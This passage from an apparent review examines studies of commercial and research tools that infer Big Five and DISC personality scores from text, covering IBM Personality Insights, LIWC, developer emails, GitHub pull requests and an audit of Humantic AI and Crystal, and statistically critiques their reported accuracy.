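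The two scales had alphas of 0.95 and 0.86 in the executives' data, so if their random errors were unrelated, the correlation between them could be no stronger than √(0.95 × 0.86), or 0.90. The actual correlation was −0.94, so the two scores must also have shared errors, which is unsurprising when a program calculates both from the same words. In effect, the two scores gave the same information about these executives, with the sign reversed. Extraversion overlapped with them almost as much, correlating 0.76 with conscientiousness and −0.84 with neuroticism.

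Psychogios and colleagues explain the high correlations by saying that the scores reflect traits as people express them in text, not their actual traits. If they are right, that is a reason not to use the scores in place of a questionnaire. The texts were tweets, the kind of text IBM had trained on, so the overlap can't be due to the use of speech.

### How an average hid the reversal

Hickman and colleagues put all their correlations into a multitrait-multimethod table of the kind Campbell and Fiske proposed, then averaged them by type.

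| Type of correlation | Average |
|---|---|
| Same trait, different methods | 0.15 |
| Different traits, different methods | 0.09 |
| Different traits, same method | 0.29 |

Different traits measured by the same method thus correlated about twice as strongly as the same trait measured by different methods. Hickman and colleagues estimated that the method accounted for 20% of the variation in scores and the specific trait for 7%. This problem applies to all three methods, because different traits correlated 0.29 on average within the questionnaire, 0.29 within the observers' ratings and 0.28 within IBM's scores. IBM's scores differed from the other two in which traits correlated with each other and in how little they agreed with other measures.

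The published averages make that agreement look better than it was. For IBM's service, the average correlation for the same trait was 0.13 with self-reports and 0.15 with observers. These figures appear to ignore minus signs. A calculation from the five published correlations with self-reports gives

(0.06 + 0.18 + 0.05 + 0.17 + 0.20) / 5 = 0.13

without the sign, and

(0.06 + 0.18 + 0.05 + 0.17 − 0.20) / 5 = 0.05

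with it. The same calculation for observers gives 0.15 without the sign and −0.01 with it. The reversed neuroticism score, the service's worst failure, therefore counts as its best agreement.

Ignoring the sign is reasonable for correlations between different traits, because the sign depends on whether a researcher calls a trait "neuroticism" or "emotional stability". For the same trait it makes no sense, unless the customer knows in advance to reverse the score. An average of absolute correlations also can't get close to zero. Random scores for 166 people would typically produce an average of about 0.06, which is what Hickman and colleagues found between IBM's scores and self-reports of different traits.

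Hickman and colleagues discuss the reversal at length, but anyone who takes only the averages from their paper will conclude that the service agreed weakly with self-reports and the observers. When the signs are kept, it hardly agreed with self-reports and did not agree with the observers at all.

### Was the test too hard?

One could defend the service by arguing that it had too little text. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, the average video would contain about 475 words, fewer than the 600 IBM asked for. *Incorporating Emotion and Personality-Based Analysis in User-Centered Modelling*, a 2016 paper written when the service still used word lists, recommended at least 3,000 words, ideally reflective ones. An applicant would have to talk for 20 minutes without a break to produce that many.

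However, IBM's own figures suggest that longer answers would not have helped much. According to Hickman and colleagues, the average correlation between IBM's scores and questionnaire scores was 0.21 at 600 words and levelled off at 0.26 at 3,000 words. (It is unclear why these figures are lower than the 0.33 that IBM gave for its English service.) Five times as much text would have raised the number of people placed on the correct side of the median from 57 to 58 in 100.

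Short transcripts can't explain the neuroticism result either. Too little text adds random error, which pulls a correlation towards zero but doesn't turn a positive correlation into −0.41.

Hickman and colleagues also point to the prompt, which wasn't designed to bring out any particular trait. Someone who describes a holiday may reveal nothing about how organised they are. This is a better defence than the first, because the observers, who could also see faces and hear voices, did badly on conscientiousness too (0.07).

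Still, human readers can infer personality from text even when the prompt targets no trait. Schreiber, Jenny and colleagues (2025), in *A discourse on the use of machine learning (ML) in personality psychology*, describe a 2008 study by Holleran and Mehl in which research assistants read stream-of-thought essays. The assistants' ratings correlated with the writers' personalities, with correlations ranging from 0.29 for openness to 0.50 for conscientiousness.

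Schreiber and colleagues themselves got a much worse result with software. They trained models to predict questionnaire scores from two kinds of personal text, including life narratives. The models did not do significantly better than a program that gave everyone the median score. Reflective writing is evidently not enough by itself for accurate predictions, although IBM's models might have succeeded on the same texts.

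A third defence is that a single human observer did little better than the service. Hickman and colleagues calculated how well one observer alone agreed with self-reports, to find out whether the service could replace one member of a panel of raters. They also cite a meta-analysis of ratings by strangers. The averages in the last row of this table were calculated with the minus signs kept.

| Trait | IBM's service | One observer | Strangers in earlier studies |
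|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Openness | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Agreeableness | 0.17 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Neuroticism | −0.20 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Hickman and colleagues conclude that the service can do as well as a single observer on agreeableness, openness and conscientiousness, though they stress that all the correlations are low. This conclusion is generous to the service, because both it and the single observer were close to chance on conscientiousness, and its leads of 0.04 and 0.08 on the other two traits are too small to be reliable with 166 people. Replacing one of the three raters with the service would have made the panel worse at judging extraversion and much worse at judging neuroticism.

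The comparison is stronger evidence that short videos are a poor basis for judging personality than that the software works well. Three minutes of talk from a stranger reveals little to anyone, so even a better model might not give employers accurate personality scores from such a video.

The known faults of self-reports probably don't explain why IBM's neuroticism score disagreed with them. Self-reports and observer ratings of neuroticism correlated at 0.31, and IBM's score correlated negatively with both.

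Domain shift probably also explains part of the failure, since people talking to a camera use different words from people tweeting. Hickman and colleagues cite Golbeck (2017), who found the same problem in the other direction, when a model built on workplace emails did worse on social media than existing tools. The Hickman study can't separate this effect from the effects of short answers and an open prompt, because every participant gave short answers to an open prompt on camera.

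The study didn't follow participants' performance at work, so it doesn't show whether the scores could have predicted anything useful to an employer. The participants also weren't real applicants, who would have had a stronger reason to present themselves well.

### Student essays and scholarship letters

Essays are closer than speech to the writing that personality researchers have usually studied. For the University of Texas at Arlington dissertation *Inferring Big Five Personality Factors using Text Analysis*, 256 students wrote short essays and took an established personality questionnaire. Three programs then scored the essays: IBM's service, a similar service called Indico, and Personality Recognizer, a free research program based on word lists.

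Most of the programs' scores differed from the questionnaire's. IBM's scores were similar to the questionnaire's only on extraversion, and Indico's and Personality Recognizer's only on openness. No program's scores were similar to the questionnaire's on conscientiousness, agreeableness or neuroticism.

IBM's one success, on extraversion, is surprising because its researchers had found that trait the hardest to infer from tweets, and the correlation in the video study was only 0.06. The findings may not conflict, since the dissertation's abstract describes the results only as similar or different, without giving correlations. Two sets of scores can be similar on average even if they disagree about nearly every individual.

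*Modelling and Analysing Behaviours and Emotions via Complex User Interactions* (2019), a thesis about users of a scholarship website, shows how misleading such a comparison can be. Before relying on IBM's service, the thesis tested it on 43 applicants who had uploaded a motivation letter and filled in a Big Five questionnaire. For each trait, the thesis compared the group's average score from IBM with its average from the questionnaire. None of the five differences was statistically significant, and the thesis took this as confirmation that the service was accurate.

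That conclusion doesn't follow, for two reasons. With only 43 people, a large difference can fail to reach significance, and the published test statistics imply that the averages for extraversion and conscientiousness were about 0.4 standard deviations apart, a substantial gap. More importantly, equal averages don't show whether the service gave high scores to the right people. Randomly shuffling IBM's scores among the 43 applicants would have left the averages and the conclusion unchanged.

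The video study can show what this test would have missed, because Hickman and colleagues list the average scores from both IBM and the questionnaire, apparently on the same seven-point scale.

| Trait | IBM's average | Questionnaire average | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 4.03 | 4.04 | 0.06 |
| Openness | 5.68 | 5.48 | 0.18 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.68 | 5.05 | 0.05 |
| Agreeableness | 5.47 | 5.54 | 0.17 |
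| Neuroticism | 3.70 | 3.75 | −0.20 |

By a rough calculation, the service's average scores differ significantly from the self-reported averages only for openness and conscientiousness. A researcher who compared only averages would have judged the service accurate on extraversion, where it was no better than chance, and on neuroticism, where its scores correlated negatively with self-reports. They would also have judged it inaccurate on openness, which had the highest correlation with self-reports.

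The averages match so well because the IBM model's predictions were all close to the average. In the video study, its scores varied only about a fifth to a quarter as much as the participants' own scores.

### Better results from online profiles

One independent test strongly favoured the service, as reported in *Can online content indicate an individual's ‘real-life’ personality?* (Matthews and Hine, 2024). The researchers recruited 348 volunteers who took the 50-item IPIP questionnaire and agreed to share profiles on LinkedIn, Twitter, Reddit or the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. Excluding people with less than 1,000 words of text left 101. IBM's scores for extraversion and conscientiousness had rank correlations of 0.50 to 0.58 with the questionnaire.

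These would be excellent results for any method that infers personality from text. They are well above the 0.25 and 0.33 that IBM's researchers found for the same two traits on tweets, and sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the gap. There is no obvious reason for a model trained on Twitter to do so much better on a mixture of websites. More text per person could have helped a little, but IBM's researchers also had plenty, with about 1,000 tweets per user.

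Matthews and Hine say the service accurately estimated three of the five traits but give correlations for only two. If the three unreported correlations were much lower, the average could be close to IBM's 0.33. Matthews and Hine also had an interest in the outcome. Hine is an entrepreneur, the pair collected the text with a proprietary program, and their article recommends that employers screen applicants this way.

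The article doesn't make clear whether volunteers answered the questionnaire before or after seeing their personality reports, which were based on IBM's analysis of their profiles. Someone who has just read that they are outgoing may rate themselves as more outgoing, which would raise the correlation.

Yang, Lau and Abbasi (2022) report a less favourable result in *Getting Personal*. They found that their own model improved on several existing methods, including IBM's service and two general language models, Google's BERT and Facebook's RoBERTa, by 10% to 30% across three sets of personality data. In their view, none of the existing methods produced accurate personality scores. However, developers usually find that their own model performs best, and a model adapted to the data at hand has an advantage over a fixed commercial service.

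## Four tools on software developers' emails

Software developers write a lot at work, and on open-source projects most of that writing is public. This makes them convenient subjects for researchers who want personality scores without questionnaires, and many studies have scored their writing with general-purpose tools. Calefato and Lanubile tested four such tools on developers' emails, then reran two published studies with a different tool to see whether the findings held.

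### Fifty developers

The emails came from the mailing lists of the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. Calefato and Lanubile invited 1,000 randomly chosen developers who had each sent at least 10,000 words to the lists. Sixty-one responded, and the researchers excluded seven who failed attention checks and four who finished too quickly, which left 50.

The developers took the Mini-IPIP, a 20-item questionnaire with four statements per trait. The researchers stripped quoted replies, signatures, code and non-English words from the emails, then removed common words such as "the" and "I". This left about 1,100 words per person, and each tool scored the same text.

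LIWC only counts words in categories, so the researchers turned its counts into trait scores using the correlations Yarkoni had found in blogs. IBM Personality Insights used word embeddings and a model trained on tweets. Personality Recognizer, trained on student essays, combines LIWC's categories with a database of psychological properties of words. TwitPersonality also uses word embeddings, but its developers trained it on Facebook posts. The table shows how each tool's scores correlated with self-reported traits.

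| Trait | LIWC | IBM | Personality Recognizer | TwitPersonality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.04 | 0.02 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.06 | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.15 |
| Extraversion | −0.33 | −0.16 | 0.06 | −0.11 |
| Agreeableness | −0.15 | 0.00 | −0.12 | 0.15 |
| Neuroticism | −0.09 | −0.07 | 0.14 | none |

With 50 people, the margin of error on each correlation is roughly ±0.28. No single figure means much, but the five IBM results together are more informative. For every trait, the correlation IBM's researchers found on tweets is above the upper end of that margin, though sometimes only slightly. Five results this low would have been very unlikely if the service had worked as well on these emails as on tweets.

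LIWC's −0.33 for extraversion is the only statistically significant correlation in the table, and chance alone would produce about one such result among 19 correlations. The correlation shrank to −0.15 when Calefato and Lanubile used ranks instead of scores, so a few developers with unusual scores probably account for much of it.

### The tools also disagreed with each other

The tools also disagreed with each other. Flaws in the questionnaire could explain the results above but not this disagreement, because comparing the tools doesn't involve self-reports. Of the 27 correlations between tools on the same trait, 18 were negative, and the average was about −0.01. The highest was 0.34, between LIWC and TwitPersonality on extraversion. LIWC and Personality Recognizer share many of their word categories, yet they correlated −0.19 on conscientiousness, and their highest correlation was 0.31,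 on agreeableness.

One reason is that the tools barely distinguished between the developers. The developers' own scores had standard deviations of 0.63 to 0.93 on the five-point scale, while IBM's scores had standard deviations of 0.09 to 0.13, about a seventh as much. TwitPersonality gave all 50 developers a neuroticism score of 2.60, which is why its correlation for that trait is missing. Its scores for any other trait differed by at most 0.02 from one developer to another.

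TwitPersonality nevertheless had a smaller average error on neuroticism (0.77) than IBM's service (0.80). Calefato and Lanubile call TwitPersonality the better performer on that trait, but they warn that error measures are misleading when predictions cluster around the average.

They also describe the tools' errors as considerably worse than those in earlier research, but the comparison mixes two scales. IBM's published error of 0.12 was on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas these errors are on a scale from 1 to 5, which is four times as wide. IBM's average error on the emails was 0.68, or 0.17 on the shorter scale, which is about 1.4 times the published error rather than more than five times. If scores follow a bell curve, giving every developer the average questionnaire score would have produced an error of about 0.16, so the service did slightly worse than that guess.

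### What technical text does to the scores

Part of the problem is domain shift. A word-list program counts "kill" in "kill a process" as a violent word, though a developer only means stopping a program. *Promises and Perils of Inferring Personality on GitHub* (van Mil, Rastogi and Zaidman, 2021) gives other examples. LIWC puts "cookies" in a category of biological words, but in software a cookie is a small file that a website stores. On GitHub, a site where developers share and discuss code, the code for inserting an image starts with an exclamation mark, which one word-list model treats as a sign of high conscientiousness, high neuroticism and low openness.

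van Mil and colleagues developed the study from van Mil's master's thesis. They compared IBM's service and two word-list models with the questionnaire answers of 267 GitHub developers, who took the 44-item BFI. They also measured how much each cleaning step helped. Removing blocks of code reduced the average error by up to 36%, removing web addresses by up to 18%, and removing images by up to 11%.

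These are the largest improvements across three models and five traits, so the typical benefit was smaller. The best way to clean the text also depends on the tool. Removing numbers usually helped, but it made Yarkoni's model less accurate for extraversion and agreeableness because that model uses number words to estimate both traits.

After cleaning, van Mil and colleagues report "an average error rate of 41%". This is the average of 15 limits, one for each combination of model and trait. Each limit is the value within which 95% of the errors fell, on a scale from 0 to 1, so most developers' errors were much smaller than 0.41. But if these developers varied about as much as the Apache developers, giving everyone the average score would have kept 95% of errors within about 0.39. The study does not report correlations, so it is unclear whether any of the models could rank developers at all.

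van Mil and colleagues conclude that the three models perform about equally well and that researchers can choose any of them, with a few exceptions for particular traits. I think this is bad advice. Suppose a developer scores 0.5 for extraversion on the questionnaire, one model gives 0.3 and another gives 0.7. The models have the same error, but one describes an introvert and the other an extravert. Two researchers who followed the advice could easily reach opposite conclusions.

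### Half a million pull requests

A developer who wants to change a project's code on GitHub submits a pull request, and a project member called the closer accepts or rejects it. In *Effects of Personality Traits on Pull Request Acceptance*, Iyer, Yun and colleagues (2019) investigated whether personality affects this decision. They used IBM's service to score the personalities of 16,935 developers from their comments, and analysed 501,327 pull requests from 1,860 projects. The University of Waterloo publicised the finding in a press release, *Personality plays key role in whether developers can contribute to open source*.

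The study reports its results as odds ratios. Suppose a pull request has 3 to 1 odds of acceptance, a probability of 75%. An odds ratio of 1.05 for conscientiousness means the odds are 5% higher for a developer who is one standard deviation more conscientious, or 3.15 to 1, a probability of 76%. An odds ratio of 0.77 would instead give odds of 2.31 to 1, a probability of 70%.

Calefato and Lanubile repeated the analysis with LIWC in place of IBM's service. They had to collect the comments again, which gave them 1,853 projects instead of 1,860. To check that this made little difference, they first ran the model without personality scores and got nearly the same results as the original. The odds ratio for a developer who follows the closer on GitHub, for example, was 2.37, compared with 2.35. They then added the personality scores of the developers who submitted the requests.

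| Submitter's trait | Odds ratio with IBM | Odds ratio with LIWC |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 1.07 | 1.34 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.05 | 0.77 |
| Extraversion | 0.94 | 1.31 |
| Agreeableness | 1.01 (not significant) | 1.39 |
| Neuroticism | 0.97 (not significant) | 0.81 |

With IBM's scores, conscientious developers were more likely to have their requests accepted, and extraverted developers less likely. With LIWC's scores, both findings reversed. The association between acceptance and the conscientiousness of the person who closed the request also reversed, from 1.12 to 0.92.

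Calefato and Lanubile write that they could not confirm any of the findings about specific traits. This is a little too strong, because with both tools the odds were higher when the submitter was more open, and when the submitter and closer differed more in conscientiousness or in extraversion. But readers cannot tell whether these findings held up because they are true or because two poor measures happened to agree.

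The original data already gave reason to doubt the scores. *Effects of Personality Traits and Emotional Factors in Pull Request Acceptance* (Iyer, 2019), a master's thesis on the same research, lists the developers' percentiles on IBM's scale. The median developer was at the 98th percentile for openness, the 4th for extraversion and the very bottom for agreeableness. Developers may well be more open and less outgoing than other people, but it is much harder to believe that half of them are less agreeable than practically everyone in IBM's comparison population. The Apache developers rated their own agreeableness at 3.7 out of 5 on average. The low agreeableness scores more likely arose because people who discuss faults in code use words that IBM's model associated with disagreeable Twitter users.

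Iyer accepts that the scores may not represent developers' true personalities, but argues that this is not a problem because the study concerns personality as other developers perceive it. Perceived personality is reasonable to study, but using IBM's scores to measure it requires evidence that they match other people's impressions, which the thesis does not test. In Hickman and colleagues' video study, IBM's scores did not agree with observers' ratings overall.

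### Why a very large sample did not help

Iyer also argues that nearly 17,000 developers are enough for the analysis. They are enough to make chance errors small, but they do nothing to correct a score that measures the wrong thing. Suppose a text score is made up of

a × trait + b × writing + noise

where "writing" is some other feature of the text, such as how much of it is about bugs. If every quantity has a standard deviation of 1, the trait and the writing are unrelated, and the noise is random, the score's correlation with acceptance is

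a × (trait's correlation with acceptance) + b × (writing's correlation with acceptance)

A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of this sum, but it doesn't change a or b. In an invented example, conscientiousness helps slightly, correlating at 0.10 with acceptance, but the score barely reflects it (a = 0.05). The score mostly reflects how much people write about bugs (b = 0.5), which correlates at −0.06 with acceptance. The sum is 0.005 − 0.03 = −0.025.

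With 500 developers, the standard error is about 0.045, and a study would probably find no significant effect. With 17,000, it is about 0.008, and the study would wrongly report a statistically significant negative effect of conscientiousness.

For the submitter's conscientiousness, the published 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 1.03 to 1.07 with IBM's scores and from 0.68 to 0.79 with LIWC's. Both intervals are narrow, but they are far apart. They account for the uncertainty from sampling pull requests, but not for the possibility that the scores are invalid.

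In this study, whether pull requests were accepted may have influenced the personality scores, because the developers' comments included their discussions of those requests. A developer whose requests keep meeting objections will write more about errors and disagreements, while one whose requests go through easily may mostly write "thanks". A text score could then be associated with acceptance even if personality had no effect on acceptance.

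### A second rerun, on 211 Apache developers

The other study Calefato and Lanubile reran was their own. *A large-scale, in-depth analysis of developers' personalities in the Apache ecosystem* (Calefato, Lanubile and Vasilescu, 2019) had applied IBM's service to the emails of 211 developers. The rerun applied LIWC to the same emails.

| Question | Answer with IBM | Answer with LIWC |
|---|---|---|
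| How many groups of similar personalities are there? | three | two |
| Do core developers differ from outside contributors? | no | no |
| Do traits change when someone joins a core team? | no | no |
| Do more active developers differ from less active ones? | no | no |
| Which trait predicts becoming a contributor? | openness | none |
| Which trait predicts the number of accepted contributions? | none | conscientiousness |

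The two tools produced the same result for three of the six questions, each time showing no difference. Random scores would usually produce that result too, so the agreement is no evidence that either tool works.

The original result for openness was also less certain than reported. Calefato and Lanubile mark it as significant at the 1% level, but the published estimate and its standard error imply a p-value of about 0.02. If the scores ran from 0 to 1, as IBM's raw scores did, a developer who scored just 0.01 higher on openness had 72% higher odds of becoming a contributor, so the finding rested on very small differences between scores.

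Calefato and colleagues had also concluded that developers' personalities are stable over time, and the rerun appeared to confirm it. But both studies tested only whether the group's typical scores shifted between earlier and later emails. Random scores would pass that test too, because it doesn't check whether the same people keep scoring high. *On Developers' Personality in Large-scale Distributed Projects* (2018), an earlier paper that used IBM's service on Apache mailing lists, had instead reported that developers became more conscientious, agreeable and neurotic over time.

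### How far to trust the email test

The extra random error in a short scale like the Mini-IPIP can't explain the results. If a ten-item scale has a reliability of 0.87, four items of the same quality would have a reliability of about 0.73. Using the shorter scale would reduce a correlation of 0.33 to about 0.30, not to −0.05.

Removing common words is a more serious problem, at least for LIWC. Pennebaker and King had found that students high in neuroticism write "I" and "me" more often, and lists of common words normally include both. Removing them deletes some of the evidence and inflates the percentages for the words that remain. Suppose an email has 1,000 words, of which 450 are common words and 11 express negative emotion. Negative emotion words make up 1.1% of the original email and 2% of what is left. Yarkoni's correlations came from complete blog posts, so they do not suit text with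 the common words removed. The test was therefore unfair to LIWC, and probably to Personality Recognizer, which uses many of the same categories. Removing common words may also have harmed the embedding tools, though it is hard to say how much.

The pull-request study doesn't have this weakness, because Iyer's procedure removed code and special characters but kept common words, and the rerun used the original set-up. LIWC and IBM's service still led to opposite conclusions.

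Limited English is a less convincing explanation. Many open-source developers are not native speakers, including 201 of the 259 whose language background van Mil and colleagues tabulate. If poor English were the main problem, the tools should have been less accurate for people who said they were not fluent. IBM's agreeableness score was more accurate for them, with an average error of 0.23 compared with 0.32 for fluent writers. But only 18 people said they were not fluent, so this is weak evidence.

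The paper also contains some mistakes. Several of the root mean squared errors that Calefato and Lanubile print are smaller than the corresponding average errors, which is mathematically impossible. The figures make sense if nobody took the square root. In the second rerun, the two personality groups add up to 232 developers, although the study had 211. Neither mistake affects the correlations, but they make a more serious error worth considering. Matching scores to the wrong developers in a data file would also have scattered the correlations around zero, even between tools that share word categories. I know of no evidence that this happened, and anyone could check using the data and scripts the researchers published.

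The best-supported finding is that the choice of tool can reverse a study's conclusions; this finding doesn't depend on the 50 questionnaires. The email test also gives good reason to think IBM's service was much less accurate on this text than on tweets, although a weak positive correlation of about 0.2 remains possible for most traits. The test provides much weaker evidence about how LIWC would perform on complete emails.

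Calefato and Lanubile also conclude that the field needs tools built specifically for software engineering. They may be right, but their results don't establish it, because they didn't test such a tool and can't separate the effect of technical language from that of the cleaning. Training such a tool would also take far more than 50 developers, since IBM used over 1,300 people.

### Later work on developers' text

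Software researchers have continued to use word lists, often without checking whether they work. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025), in *Psycholinguistic Analyses in Software Engineering Text*, found 43 papers in the field that used LIWC to measure personality, emotional tone and other things. In 26 of them, the researchers had not formally evaluated LIWC. Researchers did raise some concerns, including that LIWC has difficulty with technical vocabulary.

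Language models should be better at recognizing from context that a developer who "kills a process" is stopping a program. But no published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare a language model's personality scores for developers with a questionnaire. The nearest evidence is on sentiment, which is simpler to judge because a single comment can be enough. *Leveraging large language models for sentiment analysis in GitHub pull request discussions* (2026) still found recurring errors involving technical terms, emotionally charged keywords and ambiguous context.

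The 50 Apache developers' emails and questionnaire scores are public, so anyone could cheaply run a current model on them. But the result would have the same ±0.28 margin, and the public version of the emails has had common words removed.

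## Résumés and LinkedIn profiles: the audit of Humantic AI and Crystal

Employers nearly always get an applicant's résumé, and often a link to a LinkedIn profile, but they rarely see the applicant's emails or tweets. Humantic AI and Crystal have sold personality scores inferred from résumés and LinkedIn profiles. Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) audited both services in *An external stability audit framework to test the validity of personality prediction*. They checked whether a person's scores stayed the same when something irrelevant changed, such as the file format of the résumé.

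### What the companies sold and claimed

Both services describe people using DISC, a system popular in management training that covers four traits: dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness. Humantic AI also returns Big Five scores. Rhea and colleagues found little research on whether DISC works for hiring, and the official DiSC website describes its scores as "not recommended for pre-employment screening".

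At the time of the audit, employers could use either service to rank applicants. Humantic AI compared each applicant with an "ideal candidate", who could be an existing employee, and returned a match score. Crystal offered a similar job-fit score. Humantic AI named Apple, PayPal and McKinsey as users, and Crystal claimed that 90% of Fortune 500 companies used its service. Neither company distinguished customers' use for hiring from other uses, such as sales.

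Humantic AI claims "85%+ accuracy" and, in a pitch to IBM's customers, promises the "Highest accuracy in the category". Crystal's *Personality API methodology* also gives an accuracy of about 85% for predicted profiles, and about 95% for people who have taken Crystal's assessment. An earlier Crystal page gave these figures as 80% and 97%.

These percentages mean little unless the company defines a correct answer. If 85% meant the share of people placed on the correct side of the median, the scores would need a correlation of about 0.89 with the true scores, nearly as high as the 0.92 correlation between the old and new versions of the BFI. Crystal based its earlier 80% figure partly on ratings from users who had read the profiles. As with IBM's portraits of its employees, people may rate a description as accurate because it is vague or flattering.

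Humantic AI also cites a study by the psychologist Tom Janz, in which its predictions for 120 people had an average correlation of 0.71 with their observed behaviour. Humantic AI compares this with 0.35 for IBM's service. But IBM's researchers compared their scores with questionnaires, so the two figures measure different things.

Much of the evidence behind these scores is profile information rather than writing style. Crystal's signals include job titles, skills and industries. For example, "nurse" raises the steadiness score and "president" raises dominance. The job title "publicist" and the skill "import/export" both add exactly 28.97 to conscientiousness, the highest value in the published lists, so some of the weights may come from very few people. Humantic AI limits language to less than half of its analysis and also uses signals such as the number of LinkedIn recommendations a person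 has written for others.

Using a job history may be sensible, because a résumé contains little ordinary prose. It usually leaves out "I", one of the words that Pennebaker and King linked to neuroticism, and it describes achievements rather than feelings. But a score that depends on someone's occupation can't distinguish well between applicants with similar careers. Crystal's four scores add up to 100, and the median student in the audit got about 60 for conscientiousness, so it was the dominant trait for at least half of the students.

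### How the audit worked

Rhea and colleagues recruited 94 graduate students in data science, engineering and mathematics at New York University. Of these, 89 supplied résumés, 92 LinkedIn profiles and 32 Twitter accounts. The researchers spent about $3,000 on subscriptions and scored the material between November 2020 and September 2021. They compared pairs of inputs from the same person that differed, as far as possible, in only one respect.

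The auditors first tested rank order with Spearman's correlation, which compares people's ranks rather than their scores. They required a correlation of at least 0.90 on every trait, the usual minimum for decisions about individuals.

The second test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, was for detecting shifts in the average. A service could keep everyone in the same order and still add a point to every PDF's score, which would be unfair to applicants who sent plain text. For each trait, the test ranks the differences between each person's two scores by size, then adds up the ranks of the increases and the decreases separately. The two totals should be similar if neither format tends to score higher.

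The audit of Humantic AI involved 99 of these tests, so about five would have looked significant at the 5% level by chance. To allow for this, Rhea and colleagues sorted the p-values from smallest to largest and compared the *k*th with 0.05 × *k*/99. A service failed a comparison if any trait failed either test.

| What differed | Crystal, range of correlations | Humantic AI, range of correlations |
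|---|---|---|
| File format | 0.82 to 0.92 (PDF and plain text) | 0.98 to 1.00 (PDF and Word) |
| LinkedIn address added to résumé | not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| Résumé or LinkedIn profile | 0.23 to 0.53 | 0.09 to 0.39 |
| Same résumé, a month apart | 1.00 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| LinkedIn profile, 7 to 10 months apart | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.22 to 0.77 |

### Which changes moved the scores

Crystal failed on file format because dominance and influence both fell below 0.90. Two students had steadiness scores of around 30 from plain text and 60 from a PDF, and two others had the reverse. No student scored between 40 and 50 on steadiness, so a small difference in the input could apparently move someone from one cluster to another.

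However, Crystal scored the PDFs between November and January and the plain text around the start of April. Rhea and colleagues assume that its model didn't change in between, because it gave identical results at the start of April and the start of May, but it could still have been updated in February or March. Submitting both formats on the same day would have avoided this uncertainty.

The comparison of résumés with LinkedIn profiles is cleaner for Crystal, which scored both on the same day. The correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.23 for dominance to 0.53 for influence. Rhea and colleagues report no significant shifts in Crystal's averages, but their p-value for influence in this comparison is 0.0012, below their strictest threshold of 0.0025. This doesn't change the verdict, because Crystal had already failed the comparison on rank order.

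Humantic AI did worse, with correlations between résumés and LinkedIn profiles ranging from 0.09 for dominance to 0.39 for steadiness. It had scored the profiles months before these résumés, but the delay doesn't explain the low correlations. For 27 students whose original résumés didn't mention LinkedIn, Humantic AI scored both documents in the same period, and the correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.30.

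Median scores also differed between the two sources. On a scale from 0 to 10, median extraversion was 4.06 from résumés and 6.44 from LinkedIn profiles. An employer who used résumés for some applicants and LinkedIn profiles for others would have rated the LinkedIn group as far more extraverted.

By contrast, Humantic AI failed the one-month test only because the median openness score fell from 6.15 to 6.13. Every correlation was above 0.95. The Wilcoxon test can detect a tiny change if most people's scores move in the same direction. No employer would notice a difference of 0.02, so I would count this result as a pass.

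A threshold of 0.90 is also too strict for LinkedIn profiles compared over several months, since people edit their profiles. Humantic AI's Big Five correlations over seven to nine months ranged from 0.69 to 0.77, similar to the 0.70 that Park and colleagues found between neighbouring six-month periods on Facebook. Its DISC scores were less stable, with a correlation of only 0.22 for dominance.

### The email address that replaced the résumé

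Early in the audit, Rhea and colleagues noticed that a résumé containing a LinkedIn address often got exactly the same scores as the LinkedIn profile. They investigated this with their own accounts and some invented email addresses.

The auditors first submitted a résumé with both an email address and a LinkedIn address. Humantic AI took the person's name, photo and job history from LinkedIn and reported 100% confidence. The auditors then submitted a PDF that was blank except for the email address, and got the same personality scores. From then on, Humantic AI returned that profile for any résumé with that email address, whatever else the résumé contained.

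Humantic AI also linked one student's LinkedIn profile to the email address of a referee the student had listed. If the referee later applied for a job through the service, their résumé would presumably get the student's scores. In the conference version of the audit, Rhea and colleagues call this "persistent — and often incorrect — data linkage".

The link also let a résumé affect the LinkedIn profile's scores, which changed when the researchers submitted a linked résumé containing the words "sneaky" and "adversarial". Someone could perhaps have exploited this to harm an applicant. Humantic AI offered an opt-out form, but the scores remained available after the researchers used it.

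For the later tests of Humantic AI, Rhea and colleagues removed names, email addresses and links from the résumés. When they added back only the LinkedIn address, the correlation between the two versions' extraversion scores fell to 0.08. They caution that Humantic AI scored the versions about four months apart, but the dates they list are about two weeks apart. Unchanged résumés kept nearly the same ranking for a month, so the LinkedIn address almost certainly caused the low correlation.

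### How far instability rules out validity

If a service gives the same person two very different scores, the scores can't both be accurate. Suppose the résumé score and the LinkedIn score each have a correlation of *v* with the person's true trait, and their errors are unrelated. Their correlation with each other will then be

*v* × *v*

If both inputs achieved the 0.71 that Humantic AI advertises, the two sets of scores should have correlated at about 0.50. The correlation was lower for all nine traits. Errors shared by the two sets would normally raise the correlation, so the advertised figure is even harder to believe, at least for these students.

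By the same formula, the average correlation of 0.18 between Humantic AI's Big Five scores from résumés and those from LinkedIn profiles would be consistent with a *v* of √0.18, or about 0.42, which is about as accurate as the best Facebook models. The audit therefore rules out using the two inputs interchangeably in place of a questionnaire, but the scores could still be weakly related to personality. One input might also be much better than the other, though an employer could not tell which.

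The students were similar to one another, which made them harder to rank and probably lowered the correlations. But applicants for the same job also tend to be similar, so this doesn't make the test unfair.

Passing every test would not have proved that the scores were valid. Humantic AI scored 21 Twitter accounts twice, seven to nine months apart, and gave each account the same scores both times, possibly because it had stored the first results. But for the 18 students with scores from both Twitter and LinkedIn, the correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from −0.43 to 0.02, so there was no sign that they measured the same traits.

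Rhea and colleagues didn't compare the scores with a questionnaire, with ratings by people who knew the students, or with job performance. If the 94 students had also taken a Big Five questionnaire, the audit could have tested Humantic AI's accuracy directly. The audit also left out the match scores and the written personality descriptions, which recruiters may find more persuasive than numbers.

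### What the companies did next

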